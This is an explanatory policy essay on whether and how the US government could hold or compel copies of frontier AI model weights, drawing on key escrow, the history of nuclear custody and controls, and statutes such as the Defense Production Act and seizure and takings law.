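Suppose each share has a 5% yearly risk of theft and a separate 5% yearly risk of loss, and that what happens to one share doesn't affect the others. A holder who refuses to cooperate counts as a loss. If the scheme needs both of two shares, a thief must steal both:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

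But the rightful holders are locked out if either share is lost:

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

If any two of three shares are enough, a thief must steal exactly two or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

The chance of being locked out is the same, because that also takes the loss of at least two shares.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief gets the key | Yearly chance that the rightful holders lose it |
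| --- | --- | --- |
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Two shares, both needed | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three shares, any two needed | About 0.7% | About 0.7% |
| Five shares, any three needed | About 0.1% | About 0.1% |

Of the first three versions, the two-share one protects best against theft, but it's a poor choice for a government that wants to be sure of having the model in a crisis. Two-of-three is probably the sensible compromise. In the earlier example, an ordinary government copy raised the total risk of theft from 10% to 14.5%. A copy under two-of-three escrow would raise it only to about 10.7%, even if the thieves already had the encrypted file.

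This depends heavily on the holders being independent. If all three kept their shares in the same brand of vault, and each year there was a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed all three shares, the risk of theft under the two-of-three scheme would rise from 0.7% to 1.7%. The holders should therefore use different equipment, staff and buildings.

The choice of holders also determines who can open the file. If the developer and an agency each hold one of two shares, either can block the other, so the arrangement doesn't help a government that fears the developer will refuse. If a court holds a third share and any two shares open the file, the agency can open it over the developer's objection, but only if the court agrees. If two of the three holders answer to the president, as both of Clipper's key holders did, the government effectively has a copy whenever it wants one.

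A reluctant developer could do something similar to Blaze's attack by depositing an old or damaged model, and nobody would know until the government tried to use it in a crisis. A checksum wouldn't reveal the problem, because it only shows that the file hasn't changed since it was deposited. Inspectors would have to watch the developer load the model, test it against the version that customers use, and then encrypt it, preferably on the developer's premises so that no unencrypted copy leaves the building. They would have to repeat this for every new model that the government wanted in reserve.

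### Once the model is running

These protections work only while the file stays encrypted. To run the model, the holders have to combine their shares of the key and decrypt the weights, which anyone in control of the machines can then copy. The chance of theft then rises from 0.7% to that of an ordinary government copy, which is 5% in the example. Splitting the key again afterward doesn't help, because a thief who has the decrypted weights doesn't need the key.

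Clipper shared this weakness because its decryption machine had to join the key shares, but the recovered key decrypted only one chip's calls. The rule that investigators erase the key afterward wouldn't help much with weights either, because an agency could truthfully report erasing its copy without knowing that someone had already made another. Hardware that keeps weights sealed while the model runs could reduce this risk, if it could withstand attacks by a determined state.

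Escrow therefore makes the most sense for a reserve copy that the government hopes never to open. The copy could insure against a developer's bankruptcy, an attack on the developer's data centers, or its refusal to provide service during a war. To use it, the government would need enough spare computers of the right kind and people who knew how to run the model. Clipper's designers hoped to get investigators a readable call within two hours of a valid request. Starting up a frontier model from a sealed file might well take longer, which would be too slow for a military system that has to run without interruption. Escrow would add almost no protection for a laboratory that uses a model every day, as Los Alamos has done with o3.

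## Is state custody of nuclear material a good model?

Key escrow would have left phones in private hands but let the government listen to calls. The US went much further with nuclear material. From 1946 to 1964 the federal government owned all of the country's bomb-grade material, and in the early years a civilian agency, rather than the armed forces, held the finished bombs. People who want the state to control frontier AI often cite this regime, but they usually mean its early form, much of which Congress and later presidents dismantled.

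### From monopoly to licensed industry

The Army built the first atomic bombs in a secret wartime program, the Manhattan Project. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress transferred the program to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new five-member civilian body. The commission became the owner of all "fissionable material", meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that can release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction, and any private owners would be compensated. Only the commission could own a plant able to make enough of this material for a bomb. It could supply researchers and hospitals, but it could not give any one applicant enough to build a weapon.

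Even then, private organizations did most of the work. President Truman (1948) noted that leading companies and research institutions ran the government's plants and laboratories under contract.

Officials soon wanted a civilian power industry too. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under license, while the government kept ownership of the fuel and leased it to them. Pennsylvania State College started up the first reactor licensed under the new rules in 1955, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a General Electric plant in California was supplying significant power to the grid by 1957. President Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), which let companies own the fuel as well. He said in his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964) that state ownership was "no longer appropriate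 for our growing civilian industry". The government kept its powers to regulate who had the material, how they guarded it and where they exported it.

### Civilians, soldiers and the bomb

The finished bombs moved in the opposite direction, from civilian to military custody. The 1946 Act gave them to the commission but let the president order their delivery to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb, a research website on nuclear command, stresses that this provision covered physical access to the weapons, not the authority to use them.

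The armed forces wanted the bombs from the start. In May 1948 the director of Los Alamos argued against giving them custody, because the bombs needed constant expert inspection, which he thought soldiers couldn't do. A military memorandum written soon afterward warned that a function with "two masters" leaves room for failure. At a White House meeting on July 21, 1948, the armed forces' representatives argued that whoever had to deliver the bomb should also hold it. Three days later, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman announced that custody of atomic weapons belonged to the civil authorities, saying that a free society places them above the military.

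In practice, civilian custody relied heavily on the military. The Pentagon's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes one storage site, around 1950, where 11 Atomic Energy Commission employees worked with about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs. The Pentagon was one of the two sides in the custody dispute, and censors removed many of the history's figures, but Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) judge that readers can still reconstruct most of the story from it.

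When the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the military store the non-nuclear parts of bombs in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, while the AEC kept the nuclear parts at home. The next year he gave the Air Force a few nuclear parts too. For a time in the later 1950s, the military had custody of smaller bombs at its bases, while the AEC kept those above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower ended that arrangement in 1959, by which time the stockpile had grown from 13 weapons to more than 12,000. In 1967 Johnson handed over the roughly 6% that the AEC still held. The AEC's chairman had proposed this, partly to cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. The Pentagon history gives a more serious reason, that the time for decisions had shrunk "from hours to minutes".

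### Nuclear controls, applied to weights

Custody depended on everyday controls as much as on ownership. The most basic is material accounting. A plant weighs its material regularly and works out how much is missing:

missing = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and ends with 510 kg. Then 10 kg is missing. Some of it may be stuck in pipes, or the scales may be slightly off, so inspectors have to find out how much of the gap they can explain.

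In 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission found that NUMEC, a private fuel company in Pennsylvania, had returned about 200 kg less uranium-235 in its products than it had received. Processing losses explained about half of that. Mattson's documentary history, *The NUMEC Affair*, covers the long-running but unproven suspicion that the rest went to Israel's weapons program. The uranium belonged to the government, as the General Accounting Office's *Review of Accountability Controls Over Special Nuclear Materials* makes clear, but a private licensee held it. Officials could tell from the accounting that material was gone, but not when it had left or who had it.

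For weights, the formula gives zero even after a theft, because copying the files leaves the originals in place. A more useful control is to limit how much data can leave the building. Suppose a government model produces 10,000 tokens a second for all its users combined. At about four bytes per token, it needs an outgoing link of only 40 kilobytes a second. A thief using the entire link would need about 19 months to send out two terabytes of weights. The limit wouldn't stop somebody from walking out with a hard drive, so guards would still have to search people and lock the machines' ports. The limit also suits an agency much better than a company with millions of customers, whose outgoing traffic is far larger.

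The two-person rule carries over more easily. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. For weights, the rule would mean no administrator could copy or export the files without a second person's approval. The NSA's director told Congress in 2013 that the agency was adopting such a rule for system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor with that kind of access, took a huge collection of secret files. The rule might also have stopped Joshua Schulte at the CIA. It fails if the two people collude or if the second approves everything out of habit, and whoever maintains the approval software must be watched too.

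The electronic locks on nuclear weapons are harder to adapt to AI models. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied troops worked close to the bombs. A weapon with such a link won't arm without a code, and later versions disable themselves after too many wrong guesses. Engineers place the lock deep inside the weapon so that a thief can't easily bypass it. Encryption protects a model only until someone runs it, so an equivalent lock would need the sealed hardware that Gekker and colleagues hope for.

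The president controls the codes to the locks, so the locks restrain soldiers, allies and thieves, but not the president. A developer that wanted to stop its own government from using a model would need to hold the code itself, and under the White House memorandum, agencies are not to accept that arrangement.

The fourth control is secrecy by law. The 1946 Act classified all data on making atomic weapons and the material for them as "restricted data" unless the commission decided that publication was safe. People call such information "born secret" because no official had to stamp it first. Anyone who needed access first had to go through an FBI investigation. In principle the rule covers private inventors, though officials have rarely used it on them. Secrecy News initially reported that SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium, was the only case in which the government had classified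 privately generated information this way, but later learned of at least one more. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

If frontier weights were born secret, a developer could presumably still sell the model's answers, but every engineer and cloud administrator who could reach the files would need clearance, which would bring the delays and problems for foreign staff that Thiergart warned about. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts seldom allow. A secrecy rule limited to weights would therefore probably be more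 likely to survive a court challenge than one covering the research behind them. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* suggests that, under existing law, a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may already be unlawfully communicating restricted data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources.

### The spies at Los Alamos and the break-in at Y-12

Atomic bomb secrets leaked to the Soviet Union during the Second World War even though the Army guarded Los Alamos, a remote, fenced site where officers censored the mail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked there from 1944 and gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. So did Theodore Hall, a young American physicist who didn't know about Fuchs. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on sketches. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy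 of the American one. Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

According to a literature review by Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this history that even security as good as that at Los Alamos would let key ideas about AI leak, leaving rival teams close behind. This counts against Aschenbrenner's proposal for a guarded site in the desert. But the Fuchs case is better evidence about research secrets than about weights. Fuchs could carry the bomb's design in his head and on a few sheets of paper, whereas nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers. He was also authorized to see what he stole, so a two-person rule on the files wouldn't have stopped him. Such a rule could stop an engineer who works on a model but never needs to copy it.

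Even with its spies' information, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium before it could build a bomb, whereas someone who steals a finished model needs only computers to use it.

A more ordinary failure occurred at Y-12, a government complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium. On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice, cut through its fences and reached the wall of the storage building. They painted slogans on the wall and splashed it with blood, but they never got inside, and no uranium went missing. The Energy Department's inspector general found that security cameras had been broken for months and that guards, accustomed to false alarms, had assumed the noise came from maintenance workers. Private contractors ran the site and its guard force.

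The Y-12 break-in shows that government guards aren't always alert, but not that the government can't guard anything. No one is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon in more than 80 years, although the military has lost several in accidents. But people have stolen copies of the NSA's and CIA's hacking tools. State custody has worked much better for objects than for files, and weights are files. Their size makes them harder to steal, but the security record of the intelligence agencies' computer networks is still a better guide to how safe a government copy would be than the security record of nuclear weapons.

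### How weights differ from plutonium

The most important difference is that weights can easily be copied, which AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls trivial for someone with unrestricted access. A government that takes a copy of the weights doesn't reduce what the developer holds, as it would by taking plutonium. State custody in the nuclear sense would require the developer to hand over its own copies too.

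Nuclear work is also easier to detect than the use of a stolen model. Plutonium is radioactive, enrichment plants are big, and American aircraft picked up traces of the 1949 Soviet test within days. A rival's satellites may see the large data centers needed to train a frontier model, but running a stolen one takes far fewer computers, and they look like any others.

Regulators can separate civilian from military uranium by its degree of enrichment. Fuel for most power reactors is under 5% uranium-235, while bomb-grade uranium is typically around 90%, so a company can run a power plant without having bomb material. Frontier models cannot be separated this way, because the same weights that help a bank fix its software also help the NSA break into somebody else's. A developer can sell a weaker model, or one with safeguards, but whoever has the strongest model's weights has both uses. If the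 state kept frontier weights to itself, as it once kept plutonium, it would also take over much of a large commercial industry.

The US government had paid for the atomic bomb program and owned nearly all of it before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so the Act mostly moved property from one part of the state to another. Private investors paid for frontier models, so taking the weights would raise questions of compensation and legal power that hardly came up in 1946.

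A stockpile of warheads also keeps its value, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and the US maintains warheads for decades. Frontier weights become outdated much faster, as the copy of o3 at Los Alamos has, so their custodian would need constant deliveries of new ones.

The last difference is the number of holders. In 1946 only the American government had atomic bombs. Several American companies and their cloud providers already hold frontier weights, and Chinese developers are not far behind. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology in how severe and permanent its disasters could be, but says that models spread cheaply once their weights are out and that arms-control treaties may be too slow to keep up. A state monopoly makes less sense when the state would be guarding only one of many similar models.

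### Writers for and against the nuclear comparison

In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, two newsletter writers used the nuclear comparison to defend state authority over AI. One of them, Ben Thompson, argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson wrote, the US can't tolerate a company that builds an independent center of power, though he granted that current models were obviously not yet at that level.

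In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Noah Smith started from the premise that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force. Private citizens can't own nuclear bombs, and many people in the industry expect AI to become more powerful than a bomb, so Smith thinks it's unreasonable to expect any government to leave full control of AI to a company. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI and defense companies, also objected to treating a possible superweapon as ordinary private property.

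These are serious arguments about who should have the final say, but they give little support to state custody of weights. Thompson thinks that publishing models openly makes the world safer, which nobody would say about plutonium. Someone can accept his whole argument and conclude that Congress should pass laws regulating AI companies.

Smith quotes the best reply, from the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball agreed that companies probably shouldn't set policy for the military through contracts, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably have canceled Anthropic's contract. But he argued that by threatening to ruin the company over the dispute, the government told every business that "there is no such thing as private property" once it invokes national security. Smith answers that property rights have never extended to weapons that could defeat the state. That seems right for such weapons, but it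 doesn't settle whether a given model is one.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejected the comparison that month. Web Directions' *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* summarizes his essay as arguing that AI is more like industrialization than like a bomb, and that the government should regulate particular destructive uses rather than control the whole technology. Patel also worried that power-hungry leaders could easily abuse vague terms such as "threats to national security." His comparison fits the civilian economy better than Smith's does, but it fits the models themselves poorly. A model's most dangerous ability comes in the same file as its most useful ones, and unlike an industrial economy, that file can be copied onto a hard drive.

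Academic defenders tend to claim less for the analogy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model because the stakes are comparable and the concepts are familiar, though it says no analogy captures AI fully. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work point out that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that private companies build it. Hatz thinks these critics overlook the value of finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair reason to study the nuclear case, but it doesn't show that AI policy should copy it.

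### Keeping the custodian apart from the user

One part of the nuclear system does transfer well, which is separating the people who hold a weapon from the people who would use it. The US still did this in places after the military won custody. In Europe, allied countries guarded the outer perimeter of nuclear storage sites while American detachments held the warheads. The rules at the time required that unauthorized access to a weapon take "an act of force". Similarly, in American air defense, National Guard units ran over half of the active sites as late as 1969, but a federal detachment at each one with nuclear missiles controlled the plug that armed the warhead.

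A government could do something similar with weights. Staff from a civilian agency could control the machines and the keys, while soldiers and analysts used the model through a restricted connection. They could run it as often as they needed, but they couldn't copy or fine-tune it without the agency's agreement. This would protect the weights from careless or disloyal users and leave a record outside the military of any changes the military had requested.

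The AEC's experience suggests two ways civilian custody of weights could weaken. Its 11 employees at that storage site depended on soldiers to do most of the work, and a civilian agency without its own AI engineers would likewise depend on the Pentagon or the developer. Civilian custody would also come under pressure as soon as commanders relied on a model for decisions that had to be made within minutes, as the AEC's did when missiles replaced bombers. It would probably last longest for models used in slower government work, such as research or planning. Because the custodian and the military would both answer to the president, it wouldn't protect a developer from a president determined to have the weights.

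For the developer's own copy, the US system after 1964 is a better precedent than the 1946 system. Companies own reactor fuel, and the government licenses and inspects them and tells them how to guard the fuel. This is close to the mandatory security standards that Mitch and colleagues rated highest for AI companies, and it doesn't require the government to hold anything.

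## Can the US government compel a developer to hand over its weights?

Congress has passed no law for model weights comparable to the one it passed before the government took ownership of the country's plutonium. A president who wanted weights from an unwilling developer would therefore have to use older, general laws, most of them written with steel and munitions in mind. Officials mainly talk about the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported that Trump thinks the DPA and existing security laws already give him enough power over AI, and that experts call them untested on frontier models.

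No court has ruled on whether any of these laws covers a model's weights. The government would have a serious argument under the DPA, but it would probably lose narrowly against a developer that has never delivered its weights to anyone. The other laws either let the government restrict what a developer does with its weights or could be used to obtain them only in a roundabout way.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

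The DPA's power to compel is in Title I, mainly in 50 U.S.C. 4511. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in that section. The first lets an agency put a priority rating on its order, which the supplier must then fill before its other work. Defense agencies regularly use this well-established power, including for software.

The other power is much broader. It lets the president make a company accept a contract that it can fulfill but doesn't want, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires. The government used allocation in the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. It has rarely used allocation since, though both the Trump and Biden administrations used this broader power to redirect medical supplies during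 the pandemic.

Even the pandemic did not really test the government's power under the Defense Production Act (DPA). In March 2020 Trump told his health secretary to use the act to make General Motors build ventilators, which the company had never made. GM was already preparing to build them with a specialist firm. It accepted a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, and no court had to decide whether the government could have forced it to build them.

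Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that there is no other way to meet defense needs without badly disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition on Title I as a whole, but the statute requires them only for orders that control general distribution. An order to one company for one copy of a model probably wouldn't do that, and so wouldn't require the findings.

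Title VII gives the president a milder power to demand reports, inspect a company's records and property, and take sworn testimony. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that required developers to report on their largest training runs, safety tests and model weights, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials could try to stretch this power by calling the weights a company record. However, it covers only information that the government needs to administer or enforce the DPA, which wouldn't include weights that an agency wants to run for its own work.

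Title II, which Congress let lapse in 1953, would have been the best fit for weights. It let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials for national defense, with payment to the owner, if the need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways of getting them on fair terms. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the powers over prices, wages, labor disputes and consumer loans expired at the same time. A developer could argue from this history that Congress kept the power to direct contracts and supplies but gave up the power to take property.

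### Four possible demands

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. He said the Pentagon would otherwise declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA). A senior defense official said in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* that a DPA order would be meant to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk instead.

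Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the day after the threat that its legality depended on what the government demanded. He discussed the first three demands in this table. The fourth applies his reasoning to the weights.

| Demand | What the developer would have to do | What the government would get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model, first | Serve the government before other customers | Ordinary use without waiting |
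| The same model, without contractual limits | Drop its usage policy from the contract | Permission for uses the developer forbids, though the model might still refuse some |
| A retrained model | Train a version with fewer refusals | A model the developer has never sold |
| The weights | Deliver a copy of the files | A government copy that it can run, copy and fine-tune |

Nobody disputes that the government can ask to be served before other customers. The other demands depend partly on whether the Defense Production Act can force a company to supply something it doesn't normally make. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, its emergency agency, have said that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have needed to make such a power clear, and didn't. A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, partly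 supports Baker, because it lets a company reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply unless the department directs otherwise.

The major questions doctrine also supports Baker's reading. Under it, courts want clear permission from Congress before they let the executive branch use a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. It wouldn't help a company resist an ordinary priority order, since Congress obviously meant the DPA to direct industry, but it becomes more of an obstacle for the government the further a demand is from what the company already sells.

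If the government demanded a contract without usage limits, the two sides would dispute whether that was a different product. The government could argue that Claude has the same weights and abilities whatever the contract forbids, so it is only asking for different terms on an existing product. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them. The Commerce regulation also lets a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, again unless the department overrides it. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power's broad language about conditions arguably favors the government here. A defense consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could also argue that the military's Claude is custom-built for sensitive government work, and so isn't the kind of commercial product whose delivery the DPA can speed up.

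A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could cover the retraining. A court might accept that, but it would have to infer a lot from a definition.

### The FBI's attempts to compel Apple

The nearest precedent for forced retraining comes from the FBI's efforts to open locked iPhones. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI had one attacker's work phone but not the passcode. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against repeated guessing. Apple fought the order. The day before the hearing, the government said it might have another way into the phone, and it soon dropped the case.

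In a separate drug case in New York, another magistrate judge rejected the government's request, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer." No appeals court ruled on either dispute. The government had relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work, whereas the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would have a stronger case against Anthropic than it had against Apple, though judges might still balk at making a company build something so at odds with its product.

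A less famous part of the San Bernardino case is closer to a demand for weights. In a footnote to a March 2016 brief, the Justice Department noted that the FBI could modify the phone's software itself if it had Apple's source code and the secret key Apple uses to approve updates. The department hadn't demanded them because it thought Apple would like that even less, but it offered the option as less work for Apple's programmers. Handing over weights would likewise spare a developer the work of retraining its model, but it would give the government much more.

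The footnote cited Lavabit, a small encrypted email service that Edward Snowden had used. In 2013 a federal court ordered its owner, Ladar Levison, to surrender the service's encryption keys. He first supplied them as 11 pages of tiny, almost unreadable type, and the court fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable version. He then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, largely because Levison hadn't raised his main objections in the trial court. A court has therefore made a company give up a secret file that protected all its customers, but the appeals court never decided whether the order was lawful.

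Apple also argued that writing code is speech and that the First Amendment stops the government from compelling it. A developer could similarly argue that its choices about what a model should refuse are editorial, so an order to retrain the model without those refusals would make it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some decisions by websites about which posts to display are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this extends to algorithms. The question is unsettled for AI. The argument is much weaker against an order for the weights, because delivering a file doesn't require the company to express anything new.

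### An order for the weights themselves

An order for the weights would also let the government remove the model's refusals without making the hardest demand to defend, that Anthropic's engineers retrain the model. With its own copy, the government could have its staff or a willing contractor do the fine-tuning. The order would avoid the strongest First Amendment argument and the objection that the government is demanding a product that doesn't exist.

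The DPA's definitions would also help the government. "Materials" include products, items of supply and the technical information that goes with them, and the definition does not limit the term to physical objects. Officials could call the weights a product, or argue that delivering them to a military network is just a condition on how the developer provides its service.

The developer's best reply is that it sells the use of a model and keeps the weights to provide that service. A company that sells trucks to the Army doesn't normally hand over its manufacturing secrets. Another exception in the Commerce regulation fits this reply well. A company can reject a rated order for an item it makes only for its own use if it hasn't filled an order for that item in the past two years. If it has supplied some, it must accept rated orders up to that quantity.

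That exception affects developers differently. OpenAI delivered o3's weights to Los Alamos in May 2025, so the two years run until May 2027. OpenAI could argue that its newer models are different items from o3, which seems reasonable but might not persuade a judge. A developer whose model runs on another company's cloud could argue that the cloud company only hosts the weights and never bought them. Either way, voluntarily delivering weights to one agency makes it harder to refuse another. The Commerce Department can also override this exception, as it can the others.

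The purpose of allocation is to divide scarce goods, which also counts somewhat against the government. The government had to allocate copper during the Korean War because copper used in artillery shells couldn't also be used in refrigerators. Giving the government a copy of a model takes nothing away from other customers. Computing power is scarce, so an order reserving part of a developer's chips for military work would look much more like the allocations Congress had in mind. But the law's wording is broader than this purpose.

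A demand for weights is probably harder to defend than a demand to drop contractual limits, because the developer already sells the service those limits govern but has deliberately never sold its weights. A judge should also be more reluctant to let an order for weights take effect before deciding whether it is legal. A court can restore a usage policy later, but if it orders the government to delete the weights, nobody can be sure that every copy is gone.

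### Seizing the data center

Although the DPA's requisition power has lapsed, an older seizure law remains in force. It comes from the Selective Service Act of 1948 and is now at 50 U.S.C. 3816. It works in steps:

1. Congress authorizes the purchase of articles or materials exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program.
2. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery, and places an order with a company whose "plant, mine, or other facility" can produce them.
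3. The company refuses, misses the deadline, delivers the wrong quality or quantity, or won't accept a price that the government considers reasonable.
4. The president can then take possession of the company's plant and have a government agency run it to produce what the government ordered.

The government must pay for the goods and pay rent for the plant, and a person who refuses such an order can go to prison for up to three years. With the DPA lapsed during the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used this section and related laws to keep priority orders for the military in force.

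The 1948 law is a poor fit for model weights. It covers "articles or materials" and doesn't mention services, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things, not digital data. Another court could read the 1948 law differently, but a developer would cite the case. The government would also have to show that Congress had authorized the purchase exclusively for military use, a condition that fits poorly with a model that millions of people already use.

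The practical difficulties may be worse. The president can seize a plant belonging to the company that refused, but Anthropic and OpenAI run their models largely in other companies' data centers, so soldiers could occupy a developer's headquarters without getting any weights. A developer that owns its data centers is more exposed, but officials would still need the keys to any encrypted files and staff who knew how to run the model.

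### Emergency powers, export controls and secrecy orders

If a president finds an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, he can also declare a national emergency and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The act lets him block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He could use it to stop a developer from selling a model to a Chinese company, or to freeze a foreign investor's shares. Using it to take the weights for the government would be much harder to justify legally.

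The government might try to compel a handover under IEEPA by citing the words "direct and compel" in the law's list of powers and the foreign funds that own shares in American AI companies. But shareholders don't normally own a company's files. Congress also addressed confiscation separately, allowing it only when the country is in armed hostilities or has been attacked. Even then, the president can confiscate property only from foreign persons, organizations or countries that he finds took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. The 2026 war with Iran might have met the first condition, but it wouldn't have made Anthropic's weights foreign property. The tariff ruling was also about IEEPA, so the government could expect courts to be skeptical if it claimed another large power under the same law.

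Another emergency law, 47 U.S.C. 606, lets the president control or close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. Officials might argue that a large data center is such a facility. But the law was written for telephone and telegraph networks, and even if a court accepted the argument, controlling a network is very different from copying a customer's files off a server attached to it.

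Export controls give the government firmer authority over weights, but only to restrict who can get them. They can require a license before a developer sends weights abroad or lets a foreign employee in California see controlled technology. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Officials can also use export controls to restrict access to a model, as they did in the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. These powers don't require a developer to give its weights to the government. The main risk for the developer is that officials could hold up a license until it agrees to do so.

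Invention secrecy orders give the government even less power to obtain weights. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defense agencies, and if one objects to publication, the office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Thousands of these orders are in force. They usually last a year, and the government can renew them. An inventor can claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. But a developer protects its weights by keeping them secret and doesn't need to put them in a patent application. If a company tried to patent a training method, the agencies would read the application and an order might stop the company from disclosing the method, but the agencies wouldn't get the weights.

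### Taking the weights and paying for them

The president needs legal authority to take private property, even if the government pays the "just compensation" that the Fifth Amendment requires for property taken for public use. President Truman lacked that authority in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

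The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Two laws allowed seizures at the time, the 1948 act and Title II of the DPA, but the government admitted it hadn't met their conditions. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that later courts have often followed. In his view, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he goes against its wishes.

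A president who seized a developer's weights without relying on any statute would probably be in the weakest legal position. Congress has let the requisition power lapse and attached strict conditions to the remaining seizure law. The government could answer that letting a power expire isn't the same as forbidding it, and that Congress wasn't thinking about AI in 1953. Both points are true, but Truman lost the steel seizure case during the Korean War, when the army plainly needed steel.

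If Congress did authorize a taking, a developer would have a good claim to compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, which the agency wanted to use in reviewing competitors' applications. The Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because its owner can exclude others from it, so letting others see or use it can destroy the property.

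Monsanto won only in part. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed the confidentiality of such data, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Congress changed the rules in 1978. Monsanto knew the new rules when it submitted later data in return for permission to sell its products, and the Court held that it had no claim over that data. A developer should therefore check the terms before it lends an agency its weights, because it will have little ground for complaint if those terms allow other agencies to copy and use the model.

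Congress might try to use the same reasoning to require developers to deposit their weights before releasing a model. The Court limited that reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a program that made farmers set aside part of their raisin crop for the government. It held that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for part of the crop. Whether judges treated a frontier model's weights more like raisins or pesticide data would probably depend on how dangerous they thought the model was. A deposit kept only for safety testing would be easier to defend than one that the Air Force could use.

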